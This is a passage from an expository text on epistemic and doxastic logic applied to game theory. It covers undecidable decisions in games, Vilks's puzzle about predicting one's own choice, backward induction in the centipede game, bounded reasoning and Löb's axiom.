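- WF holds because no wider property meets the conditions. If hiking were also good for player 1, it would have to be a best response to the board game, and it gives her 0 instead of 3. The same is true for player 2, who would get 0 instead of 2.

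The hiking model passes the same checks, so all of Δ_1 is true in both models. B_1(I_1(board game)) is false in the hiking model, so by soundness player 1 cannot derive it. B_1(¬I_1(board game)) is false in the board-game model, so she cannot derive that either. Swapping the two models gives the same result for hiking.

A third model describes a player in this position. It consists of the worlds of the first two models and a new world where each player considers both old worlds possible. Every path from the new world leads into one of the old worlds and stays there, so Δ_1 is true at the new world. At that world, Player 1 has no opinion about whether the board game is a good decision or whether hiking is.

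The decision-maker could not derive a decision even with axioms T, 4 and 5. In the one-world models, each player is right about everything, including the other's beliefs. The accessibility relations are reflexive, transitive and Euclidean, so these models satisfy the added axioms too.

Not every equilibrium strategy in an unsolvable game has to be undecided. Suppose both players get 1 unless player 1 chooses b and player 2 chooses y, in which case both get 0:

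| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **b** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The equilibria are (a, x), (a, y) and (b, x). They form two maximal interchangeable sets, which Nash called subsolutions. In the first, player 1 chooses a and player 2 may choose x or y. In the second, player 2 chooses x and player 1 may choose a or b. Each subsolution gives a one-world model like those above. In both models a is good for player 1, so only b remains undecided for that player.

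### What causes the indecision

Hu and Kaneko's 2013 slides argue that the infinite regress is not to blame, and that the cause is that neither player can look into the other's mind. Their example is a game in which player 2 always gets the same payoff c:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, c | 0, c |
| **b** | 0, c | 1, c |

Player 2 can choose either strategy and does not need to think about player 1. Player 1 wants to match player 2's choice but cannot predict it.

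The example shows that player 1 can fail to find a good strategy even without a regress, but she can then reject her strategies. Suppose she believes that player 2 is indifferent and therefore regards both of his strategies as good. She predicts both, and neither a nor b is a best response to both, so she reaches a negative decision on each. Hu reports that players reach a positive or negative decision on every strategy if their criteria have finite depth. Player 2's independence explains why player 1 cannot find a good strategy. With the regress, she cannot reject her strategies either, and explaining this also requires the circularity of the Nash criterion, which allows two separate solutions.

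### An equilibrium nobody can name

Kaneko and Nagashima had already found another kind of undecidability in 1996. It arises in a game with a single equilibrium, so it has nothing to do with interchangeability. Their logic is GLω, the infinitary version of KD4, and the players may use randomised strategies. Player 1 chooses a1 or a2, player 2 chooses b1 or b2, and player 3 chooses c1 or c2. The payoffs are in that order:

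| | b1, c1 | b2, c1 | b1, c2 | b2, c2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 9 | 0, 1, 1 |
| **a2** | 1, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 8 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, the players choose a1, b1 and c1 with these probabilities:

- a1: p = (30 − 2√51)/29, or about 0.54
- b1: q = (2√51 − 6)/21, or about 0.39
- c1: r = (9 − √51)/12, or about 0.15

Each player is indifferent between the two strategies they mix. Player 2, for example, gets 1 − p from b1 and p(1 − r) from b2, and both are about 0.458.

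The players have common knowledge of the axioms for real closed fields. These include the usual laws of arithmetic and order, and the axioms that every positive number has a square root and every polynomial of odd degree has a root. The players can derive from these axioms that the game has an equilibrium, and this is common knowledge too. To play the game, however, they need a particular equilibrium that is commonly known to be one. In symbols, they have C(∃x Nash(x)) but need ∃x C(Nash(x)), where Nash(x) means "x is an equilibrium" and C means common knowledge.

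Kaneko and Nagashima prove that the players can derive ∃x C(Nash(x)) only if their language has expressions for the probabilities in some equilibrium. The language has symbols for 0, 1, addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so its expressions can denote only rational numbers, but p, q and r are irrational. The players therefore cannot derive ∃x C(Nash(x)), and they cannot derive its negation because that would require the game to have no equilibrium. A player who tests one combination of rational probabilities after another will reject each one and never finish.

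Adding a symbol for square roots and a suitable axiom to the language lets the players name this equilibrium. Other games may require a still richer language, because every algebraic number between 0 and 1 occurs in an equilibrium of some three-person game. If the language has a name for every real algebraic number, the players can find an equilibrium in any finite game. The original language is enough for two-person games with rational payoffs, because these always have an equilibrium in rational probabilities. It needs subtraction and division for this, since without them the players could not name a probability such as 2/3.

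Kaneko and Nagashima argue that the players cannot notice that their language is too poor, because they can derive neither the positive nor the negative statement. The argument is convincing for players who can reason only within the given language. But a person who had proved that there is exactly one equilibrium could name it and tell the others to play it. The result concerns the expressions available to the players. In the battle of the sexes, by contrast, the players can name both equilibria and still have no reason to choose either.

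### How far the likeness to Gödel goes

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that in a consistent formal theory of arithmetic there is a sentence that the theory neither proves nor refutes. Hu compares this with the player who can derive neither B_1(I_1(s_1)) nor B_1(¬I_1(s_1)), but attributes her difficulty to a different source, "strategic unpredictability".

The game has little else in common with Gödel's theorem. If the unprovable sentence is added to arithmetic as an axiom, the theorem applies to the new theory too, so arithmetic remains incomplete after any such repair. In the battle of the sexes, one further assumption about which activity is good is enough to derive a decision. Anyone can also tell from the payoff table whether a game is solvable, while no general procedure determines which sentences of arithmetic are provable. Finally, Gödel had to construct his sentence by coding proofs as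 numbers, whereas two models with one world each are enough to show that the game has no derivable decision.

The three-person game is no closer to Gödel's case, because it uses the arithmetic of the real numbers, and Alfred Tarski showed that the axioms for real closed fields prove or refute every sentence in their language. Sentences that can be neither proved nor refuted appear only when one asks what the players commonly know about a particular equilibrium.

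### Information that singles out an equilibrium

If payoffs and logic are not enough to determine a decision, the players need another source of information. Hu and Kaneko (2026) add an "identifier", a particular equilibrium (s*_1, s*_2), to the criterion. Player 1's predictions must include s*_2, and player 2's must include s*_1. They prove that this gives a definite set of decisions exactly when the identifier belongs to only one subsolution.

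In the battle of the sexes, either equilibrium can serve as the identifier. Even a small part of this information changes what player 1 can derive. If she believes that player 2 regards the board game as a good decision for him, she can reject hiking by N0, because hiking is not a best response to the board game. Every two-by-two game with an equilibrium has an identifier for each of its subsolutions, but larger games may not:

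| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **b** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **c** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game has six equilibria and six subsolutions, and each equilibrium belongs to two of them. Suppose the identifier is (a, x). In one subsolution, player 1 chooses a and player 2 is free to choose x or y. In the other, player 2 chooses x and player 1 is free to choose a or c. If each player thinks he or she has the free choice, they may end up with (c, y) and get nothing. They could avoid this by playing a and x, but the criterion is meant to find all the good decisions and gives the identifier no special status among them.

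Hu and Kaneko discuss two possible sources of an identifier: the game itself and experience in a wider social setting. If both players get 2 from one equilibrium and 1 from the other, they may both expect the better one. This does not work in the battle of the sexes, where the players rank the equilibria differently. Social experience can make one equilibrium stand out, much as in Thomas Schelling's account of focal points. Hu and Kaneko see the Nash theory as marking the boundary of the situations in which beliefs about payoffs and logical ability are enough for a decision, and they do not regard the need for further information as a failure of the theory.

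That is a reasonable defence, but it does not explain where the extra beliefs come from. The formal theory is also incomplete. Hu and Kaneko's 2026 criterion uses sets of strategies and has no belief operators to separate a player's own decisions from her predictions. They report that a full version with explicit layers of belief exists for rationalizability, but that finding one for this formulation of the Nash theory is still an open problem.

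### Reciprocal empathy

The regress also raises a doubt about realism, since nobody goes through infinitely many levels of belief. Hu and Kaneko (2022), in *Epistemic Infinite-Regress Logics*, put a bound on the depth of formulas and found that the smallest meaningful bound is 3. Their 2024 logic of reciprocal empathy develops this idea. It adds to KD_β, the version of KD with depth bound β, an operator Pc_i(C_1, C_2) for what person i perceives of a shared situation and attributes to the other. The axiom is:

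Pc_i(C_1, C_2) → B_i(C_i) ∧ B_i(Pc_j(C_1, C_2))

If person 1 has such a perception, she believes C_1 and believes that person 2 has the corresponding perception. A rule like the one for Ir_i makes Pc_i the weakest operator that satisfies the axiom. Applying the axiom to each person in turn gives an equivalence:

Pc_1(C_1, C_2) ↔ B_1(C_1 ∧ B_2(C_2 ∧ Pc_1(C_1, C_2)))

Person 1 puts herself in person 2's position and from there returns to her own perception. Hu and Kaneko compare this to someone standing between two mirrors, who understands the whole series of images once the first image reappears inside another. If C_1 and C_2 contain no belief operators, Pc_1(C_1, C_2) has depth 1, and the two belief operators in front of it bring the depth to 3.

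With a bound of 3, person 1 can derive B_1(C_1), B_1(B_2(C_2)) and B_1(B_2(B_1(C_1))), but the language has no formulas with deeper nesting of beliefs. But in the models, Pc_1(C_1, C_2) is true only if the conditions hold along alternating paths of every length, as for Ir_1. Hu and Kaneko call this "latent infinity". Raising the bound lets person 1 state more of the series.

A depth bound of 3 is enough only for a regress about facts. The Nash criterion contains beliefs, since N1 includes B_2(B_1(I_1(s_1))), which has depth 2. Pc_1(N_1, N_2) therefore has depth 3, and the logic must allow two further levels, so the bound has to be at least 5. The new operator gives a finite description of the player's reasoning, but it adds no grounds for a decision in the battle of the sexes, because the two one-world models still satisfy all the assumptions.

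### Two people who agree to meet again

Hu and Kaneko apply the logic to an example by David Lewis. Two people are talking, and one has to leave before they finish, so he says he will return to the same place the next day. Lewis observed that the other will expect him to return, that he will expect her to expect it, and that there may be one or two more orders of expectation. In Hu and Kaneko's version, each says "I will come tomorrow."

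Let S_i be "person i says 'I will come tomorrow'", let t be "tomorrow has arrived", and let c_i be "person i comes". For person 1, they assume:

| Assumption | Formula |
|---|---|
| Both notice when the day arrives. | t → Pc_1(t, t) |
| They hear each other's words face to face. | S_1 ∧ S_2 → Pc_1(S_1, S_2) |
| They trust each other's words. | Pc_1(S_1 → (t → c_1), S_2 → (t → c_2)) |
| Person 1 comes if there is a shared expectation that both will. | Pc_1(c_1, c_2) → c_1 |
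| She believes that person 2 acts in the same way. | B_1(Pc_2(c_1, c_2) → c_2) |

Suppose both have said that they will come, and the next day arrives. Person 1 then reasons and acts as follows:

1. Pc_1(S_1, S_2). She has heard the promises and believes that person 2 has too.
2. Pc_1(t → c_1, t → c_2). This follows from line 1 and their trust in each other's words, by a version of axiom K for Pc_1.
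3. Pc_1(t, t). The day has arrived.
4. Pc_1(c_1, c_2). This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. c_1. She comes, by the fourth assumption.
6. B_1(Pc_2(c_1, c_2)). This follows from line 4 by the axiom for Pc_1.
7. B_1(c_2). She expects him to come, by line 6 and the last assumption.

If the corresponding assumptions hold for person 2, he also comes and expects her, so they meet. If they hold only for person 1, she still comes and expects him, but he may stay away, for instance because he is from a community where people do not take such promises seriously. If he does, her expectation is false, which KD allows.

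The assumptions that people notice the time and hear each other's words rest on their physical surroundings and some basic education. The assumption that they trust promises depends on the conventions of their society, so Hu and Kaneko regard it as the crucial one for social behaviour.

They also consider a bound of 2. Pc_1(C_1, C_2) then has to be replaced by B_1(C_1) ∧ B_1(B_2(C_2)), which they call mere empathy. Person 1 can still derive that she comes, given a correspondingly weaker assumption about when she acts. But the assumption that person 2 acts in the same way now has depth 3, so she cannot use it to predict that he will come. She believes that he believes he will come, but without the truth axiom it does not follow that she believes he will come.

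She could still expect him without beliefs of depth 3. If she believes that he has promised to come and that he keeps his promises, she has B_1(c_2) at depth 1. Reciprocal empathy also lets her understand his reasons. If he would stay at home unless he expected her, her trust in his promise should depend on whether he trusts hers, and she needs the deeper beliefs to take this into account.

The promises also serve as an identifier. Two people who want to meet face a game with at least two equilibria, because if either stays away, the other has no reason to come. They cannot tell from the payoffs alone whether to expect a meeting. Once they have exchanged promises, and each trusts the other's promise and believes that the other trusts theirs, they have a reason to expect the equilibrium in which both come.

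## A decision-maker who reasons about her own choice

A player predicts what the other player will do by assuming that he follows a rule. If she knows that she follows one too, she should be able to predict her own choice in the same way. In *A Logic for Changing Beliefs with Applications to Reasoning about Choice and Games*, Vilks (1999) shows that this leads to a contradiction, even when one person faces a simple choice alone.

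### Vilks's puzzle

Suppose Ann is sure that it will rain, so she prefers taking her umbrella to leaving it at home. Let a be "Ann takes her umbrella", b "Ann leaves it" and pref "Ann prefers taking it". Vilks's three premises are then:

| Premise | Formula | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| S | (a ∨ b) ∧ ¬(a ∧ b) ∧ pref | She does exactly one of the two things and prefers taking the umbrella. |
| P | ¬B(¬a) ∧ ¬B(¬b) | She considers both actions possible. |
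| R | (S ∧ P) → a | If S and P are true, she takes the umbrella. |

R is a mild rationality condition. It requires nothing of Ann if she is convinced that she can't take the umbrella, for instance because she thinks she left it on a train.

The three premises imply a, and they are consistent. Consider a model with two worlds, where Ann takes her umbrella at w and leaves it at v. At both worlds she prefers taking it and considers both worlds possible. S, P and R are all true at w. R is false at v, because there she leaves the umbrella although she considers both actions possible. At w she considers v possible, so she does not believe R there, and she chooses rationally without being sure that she will.

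Now suppose that Ann does believe R, and that she believes S and P as well:

1. (S ∧ P ∧ R) → ¬b. This is a tautology, since the premises imply a and S excludes doing both.
2. B((S ∧ P ∧ R) → ¬b). This follows from line 1 by necessitation.
3. B(S ∧ P ∧ R) → B(¬b). This follows from line 2 by K.

But P includes ¬B(¬b). So if P is true, Ann cannot believe all three premises, although each seems harmless to believe about oneself. Vilks points out that game theorists' usual common knowledge assumptions imply such beliefs.

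The proof uses only K and necessitation, so it still works without the truth axiom T. Weakening introspection does little to avoid the contradiction. With axiom 5, Ann believes P whenever P is true, so her belief in S and R is enough for a contradiction. Without axiom 5, she can believe S and R while P is true, but only if she fails to notice that she considers both actions possible. In KD, she can also believe all three premises if P is false, in which case she has already ruled out leaving the umbrella but believes that she has not. Axiom 4 excludes this case, because in KD4 an agent who believes she lacks a belief does lack it.

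### Predicting one's own choice

Vilks traces the problem to Frederic Schick and Isaac Levi. Schick (1988), in *Self-knowledge, uncertainty, and choice*, starts from the economist G.L.S. Shackle's claim that nobody could choose anything if history were a book already written. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, says that Schick and Levi both defend versions of a narrower claim, that a person choosing between options cannot be certain which one she will take.

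*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) states the claim as a norm: a person should regard every option as a serious possibility while she deliberates. P is then true of anyone who has a choice to make, and Ann has to give up R. While she is still choosing, she cannot take for granted that she will choose rationally.

Levi also argues that a decision-maker should not assign probabilities to her own options. In the rain, taking the umbrella gives Ann a payoff of 2 and leaving it gives her 0. Suppose someone offers her a bet that pays 10 if she takes the umbrella. At any price up to 10, accepting the bet and taking the umbrella is at least as good for her as refusing the bet. If the highest price she would pay measures her probability of taking the umbrella, she is certain that she will take it, so leaving it is no longer a serious possibility. The same argument works for every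 choice, so only the best options would ever count as options, and principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out.

Rabinowicz objects that Ann's willingness to both bet and take the umbrella does not show that she is willing to bet. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may want to both swerve and accelerate, but she will not want to accelerate if she doubts that she will swerve. Levi replies that Ann chooses the bet and the action together and controls both, so such doubts cannot arise. Rabinowicz concludes instead that bets do not measure probabilities when the offer of a bet changes what a person is likely to do.

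In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek adds that Ann's probabilities for her options would have to vanish when she started to deliberate and reappear when she stopped, although she had learned nothing in between. Hájek also describes someone choosing between two universities when one raises its offer by $10,000. It is natural for her to think she is now more likely to go there, even if she is still undecided.

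These are good objections to banning probabilities, but they do not solve Vilks's puzzle. P excludes only certainty, so Ann can think that she will probably take her umbrella and still consider both actions possible. But she cannot be certain of S, P and R together.

Giving up R loses little in games where the players choose simultaneously. Rabinowicz proposes replacing common belief in rationality with mutual belief, in which everyone believes that everyone *else* is rational, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on. In the standard example, player 1 chooses U because she believes that player 2 is rational, and she needs no belief about her own rationality. The proposal works only without T, because under mutual belief player 1 believes that player 2 believes player 1 is rational, and with T player 1 would have to believe it too. When players move in turn, a player may also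 need to predict her own later choices. Levi allows this, because his thesis covers only the options she is deliberating about now.

In *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, Gaifman (1999) reaches a similar restriction by comparing choice with the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"). In his example, Adam can take one box containing $10 or two such boxes. Mr Z., whom he trusts completely, promises him another $100 if he chooses irrationally. Taking one box to get the bonus would be rational, so it would not earn the bonus. Taking both boxes therefore seems to be the rational choice. But then taking one box is irrational and worth $110, which makes it seem rational again.

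Gaifman's solution is that Adam cannot use the promise when he deliberates, so he should take both boxes. Someone who took one box on a whim would get the bonus. A promise to reward *rational* choice is just as useless to Adam. He will take both boxes and get the $100, but he should not pay someone $11 to open the second box, since that would be irrational and lose him the bonus. Gaifman generalises this into a principle of acyclicity, which rules out such loops in an agent's deliberation and implies restrictions on self-prediction like Levi's. Ann's belief in R is also a premise about whether her choice will be rational.

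One could instead deny that an option has to be something the agent considers possible. Ann may be certain that she will not leave her umbrella and still be able to leave it. Levi refuses to count such actions as options, which Rabinowicz calls controversial. If we replace P with "she is able to do either", a formula without belief operators, she can consistently believe all the premises and conclude that she will take the umbrella. *Reasoning About Games* (Fitting 2006) uses a logic that allows this distinction between what an agent can do and what she considers possible, with one kind of operator for what players know and another for how the game can continue.

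This solution works, but it does not describe Ann before she has made up her mind. Hansson (2017), in *Uncertainty and Control*, calls uncertainty epistemic if it comes from a lack of knowledge, and agentive if it comes from not having made full use of one's power to decide. Ann needs a forecast if she does not know whether it will rain, but she needs to make a decision if she does not know whether she will take her umbrella. KD represents both kinds of uncertainty in the same way, as believing neither A nor ¬A.

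### Beliefs at different stages

Vilks's own diagnosis is that a single belief operator has to stand both for what Ann believes before she reasons and for what she believes afterwards. His logic, AX, therefore has an operator for each stage of her reasoning: B^0, B^1, B^2 and so on. Its only rule is modus ponens, and besides the tautologies it has these axioms:

- B^t(A), if A is a tautology.
- (B^t(A) ∧ B^t(A → C)) → B^t(C). Axiom K holds within each stage.
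- B^t(A) → B^(t+1)(A). She forgets nothing.
- B^t(A) → B^(t+1)(B^t(A)). She notices one stage later that she believed A.
- ¬B^t(A) → B^(t+1)(¬B^t(A)). She also notices one stage later that she did not believe A.

Necessitation holds only with a delay. If a theorem mentions the decision-maker's beliefs up to stage t, she believes it from stage t + 1. Each model gives the truth values of the atomic propositions and, for every stage, the set of formulas she believes. The models contain no possible worlds. Vilks proves that AX is sound and complete for the models whose belief sets meet the conditions in the axioms.

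Let P^0 and R^0 be P and R with B^0 in place of B. Suppose that P^0 is true, and that Ann believes S and R^0 at stage 0. Her reasoning then goes as follows:

1. At stage 0, she cannot yet apply R^0, because it tells her what she will do only if P^0 is true, and she has not noticed that it is.
2. At stage 1, she notices that she had ruled out neither action, so she believes P^0.
3. She still believes S and R^0, so at stage 1 she also believes a and ¬b.

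B^1(¬b) does not contradict ¬B^0(¬b). Ann now believes she will not leave her umbrella, and remembers that she used to consider leaving it possible.

These assumptions are consistent, because they all hold in a model where Ann takes her umbrella, believes at stage 0 only S, R^0 and their tautological consequences, and adds at each later stage only what the axioms require. In this model, all her beliefs are true at every stage. Axiom D also holds at each stage, although AX does not contain it.

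The delay is necessary even with several operators. If Ann believed P^0 at stage 0, she would also believe ¬b at stage 0 by K, which would contradict P^0.

Levi could agree that her deliberation is over at stage 1, because leaving the umbrella is no longer a serious possibility for her. Levi and Vilks disagree about stage 0, where Vilks allows her to believe that she will choose rationally, since she has not yet worked out what this implies.

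### The centipede game

In the centipede game, two players take turns to stop the game or pass. Here is a version with four moves, with payoffs from the first part of Fitting's five-move game:

| How the game ends | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops at move 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Player 2 stops at move 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Player 1 stops at move 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Player 2 stops at move 4 | 3 | 6 |
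| Player 2 passes at move 4 | 6 | 5 |

Backward induction starts from the last move. At move 4, player 2 gets 6 by stopping and 5 by passing, so he stops. Player 1 expects this at move 3 and stops, because stopping gives 4 and passing would lead to 3. Player 2 therefore stops at move 2, and player 1 stops at move 1. Player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1, although both would have done better if they had always passed.

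Vilks assumes that a player will not pass if he believes that the other would then stop at once and also considers it possible that he himself will stop. Another assumption ensures that players do not rule out in advance the moves that backward induction recommends. Suppose both assumptions and the description of the game's rules and preferences are true, and both players believe this, believe that the other believes it, and so on up to the third order. Then, with ordinary belief operators that satisfy K, 4 and 5, player 1 stops at move 1.

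In the two-player version of AX, this does not follow. At move 4, the rationality condition applies only if player 2 believes the statement "I pass if and only if I pass". He believes it because it is a tautology. But player 1 need not believe that he does, because AX does not make players believe in each other's logical ability. She therefore cannot conclude that he would stop at move 4, and backward induction fails at its first step. Player 1 has the same difficulty in Kaneko and Nagashima's GLp.

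Vilks restores the result by assuming that both players have exactly the same beliefs at every stage. They then work backwards one move at a time:

| Stage | What both players have concluded |
|---|---|
| 1 | If player 1 passes at move 3, player 2 will stop at move 4. |
| 2 | If player 2 passes at move 2, player 1 will stop at move 3. |
| 3 | If player 1 passes at move 1, player 2 will stop at move 2. |

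If player 1 is rational at stage 3, she stops at move 1. This follows if the conditions on rationality and possibility hold from stage 0 to stage 3, and both players believe from the start that these conditions hold up to stage 2.

Vilks calls the assumption of identical beliefs a drastic simplification. It excludes any difference of opinion, so player 1 cannot be wrong about player 2's payoffs while player 2 is right about them. Even so, the derivation shows that backward induction requires time as well as beliefs about rationality. Each move before the last adds a stage, so by the same pattern a game with 100 moves would need 99 stages.

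### Logical omniscience

Even in AX, Ann reasons perfectly about everything except her own beliefs. At stage 0 she already believes every tautology and every tautological consequence of her beliefs. In KD, necessitation and K extend this to every theorem, however long its proof, and to whatever follows from her other beliefs. If two statements are logically equivalent, she believes both or neither. Logicians call this logical omniscience. If a logically omniscient agent believed the rules of chess, she would also believe the correct answer to whether White can force a win.

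People reason very differently from the decision-maker in this model. In a well-known experiment by Peter Wason, participants see four cards, each with a number on one side and a colour on the other. The visible sides are 3, 8, red and brown. Participants have to say which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with an even number is red on the other side. The answer is the 8 and the brown card, but most people get it wrong.

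Solaki's *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Resource-Bounded Agents* presents a logic in which each inference uses up some of the agent's resources. The operator stands for knowledge and satisfies T. The models contain both ordinary worlds and impossible worlds, and a list fixes which formulas are true at each impossible world. The list can omit C even if it includes A and A → C, but it cannot include both A and ¬A, so any contradictions are implicit. The agent knows a formula if it is true at all the worlds she considers possible, including the impossible ones.

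To draw a conclusion, the agent must have the right inference rule and enough cognitive capacity to use it. Each use of a rule reduces her capacity and adds the conclusion to every world she considers possible in which the premises hold. If a world already contains the conclusion's negation, she stops considering it possible. She can also learn and forget rules.

In Solaki's example, Alice sees a card with an 8 and a brown card, and knows that any card with an even number on one side is red on the other. By modus ponens she can infer that the first card is red on the other side. To infer that the brown card has an odd number, she needs modus tollens, which goes from "if A then C" and ¬C to ¬A. Experiments suggest that people find this harder. Suppose Alice has 5 units of cognitive capacity, modus ponens uses 2 and modus tollens uses 4. After the first inference she has 3 left, so she cannot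 make the second and still considers it possible that the brown card has an even number.

In Solaki's logic, K and necessitation fail for knowledge. Alice can know A and A → C without knowing C, and she can fail to know some tautologies. Introspection also becomes a series of steps that take effort, so she does not automatically have infinitely many beliefs about her beliefs. But the modeller has to specify how much effort each step takes, and Solaki leaves the best way to choose these amounts to further work. The logic also covers only one agent. Its inference rules apply to formulas without knowledge operators, so it cannot yet represent Ann's reasoning from R, which is about her own beliefs.

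### KD and Löb's axiom

Vilks's puzzle depends on a premise about Ann's own beliefs. An axiom that concerns such premises in general, named after the logician Martin Löb, makes KD inconsistent:

B(B(A) → A) → B(A)

By this axiom, an agent who believes that she is right about A if she believes it must already believe A. With ⊥ for any contradiction, the proof is short:

1. ¬B(⊥). This is axiom D.
2. B(⊥) → ⊥. This follows from line 1 by propositional logic.
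3. B(B(⊥) → ⊥). This follows from line 2 by necessitation.
4. B(B(⊥) → ⊥) → B(⊥). This is an instance of Löb's axiom.
5. B(⊥). This follows from lines 3 and 4, and it contradicts line 1.

The conditions on the accessibility relations also conflict. Löb's axiom is valid only on frames where every path from world to world eventually ends, but on a serial frame every path can continue forever.

Löb's axiom is appropriate if B(A) means that A is provable in a formal theory such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers. Löb proved that arithmetic can prove "if A is provable, then A" only when it can prove A. If A is a contradiction, this gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Under this reading, axiom D means that arithmetic is consistent. This is true but not provable in arithmetic, so KD's necessitation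 rule cannot be applied to it.

Löb's proof uses a sentence C that is provably equivalent to "if C is provable, then A". Gödel's method of coding sentences as numbers supplies such a sentence. The same argument would apply to an agent who satisfies K, necessitation and axiom 4 if C ↔ (B(C) → A) were a theorem for some C. If she believes C, she believes B(C) → A, and by axiom 4 she believes B(C), so she believes A. By necessitation, she believes B(C) → B(A). If she believes B(A) → A, she can infer B(C) → A, which is equivalent to C. She therefore believes C, and so she believes A.

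KD has neither axiom 4 nor any such theorem, so ordinary belief need not obey Löb's axiom. It would also be strange to require this. Before looking out of the window, Ann can trust her own judgment about the weather, and so believe that if she believes it will rain, it will. Under Löb's axiom, that trust alone would make her believe that it will rain. An agent in KD45 trusts all her beliefs in this way, so under Löb's axiom she would have to believe everything.

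### The modeller's view and the agent's own

A modeller can see every world in a model and which one is actual, while the agent sees only the worlds she considers possible. *Two Tales of Epistemic Models* (Liu, 2019) calls a world a "doxastic blindspot" if the agent does not consider it possible at any world. In the first two-world model from the background section, v is player 1's blindspot. If v is the actual world, the modeller can truly say that player 2 chooses R and that player 1 does not believe it. Player 1 cannot sensibly say this about herself, just as nobody can sensibly assert "it is raining, but I don't believe it", an example that goes back to G.E. Moore.

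Liu also shows that giving an agent the modeller's information can change what she knows. Suppose that at w she considers both w and v possible, but at v she considers only v possible, and that p is true only at w. This relation is reflexive and transitive but not Euclidean. At w, she does not know p. If she knew the model and which worlds she considered possible, she could infer that she was at w, because only there would she consider both worlds possible, and therefore that p was true. She would have learned p just by thinking about her own state of mind, and the model would no longer describe her. Liu concludes that such an agent cannot know how her own knowledge is structured.

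This argument does not work against an agent in KD45, because at every world she considers possible, she considers the same worlds possible as she actually does. But how she could come to know such a model is still an open question. Robert Aumann wanted to combine the two views by having each state describe the world completely, including what every player does and believes. A player who assigns probabilities to such states also assigns probabilities to her own actions, which Levi rejects.

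Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, argues that reasons explain the difference between predicting and deciding better than points of view do. Someone who predicts that she will lose a game relies on evidence, such as her opponent's skill, while someone who decides to lose relies on what she thinks counts in favour of losing. Similarly, Ann can predict that she will take her umbrella from what she knows about her own rationality, but her reason for taking it is the rain.

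Hu's approach to games allows for this difference. In the standard example, player 1's reasoning ends in B_1(I_1(U)), the belief that U is a good decision, and she can reach this belief without predicting that she will choose U. An analyst who wants to predict her choice has to add a non-logical axiom that she chooses what she believes to be good. This axiom can be true of player 1, and player 2 can believe it about her, even if she does not take it for granted while she is still deciding.
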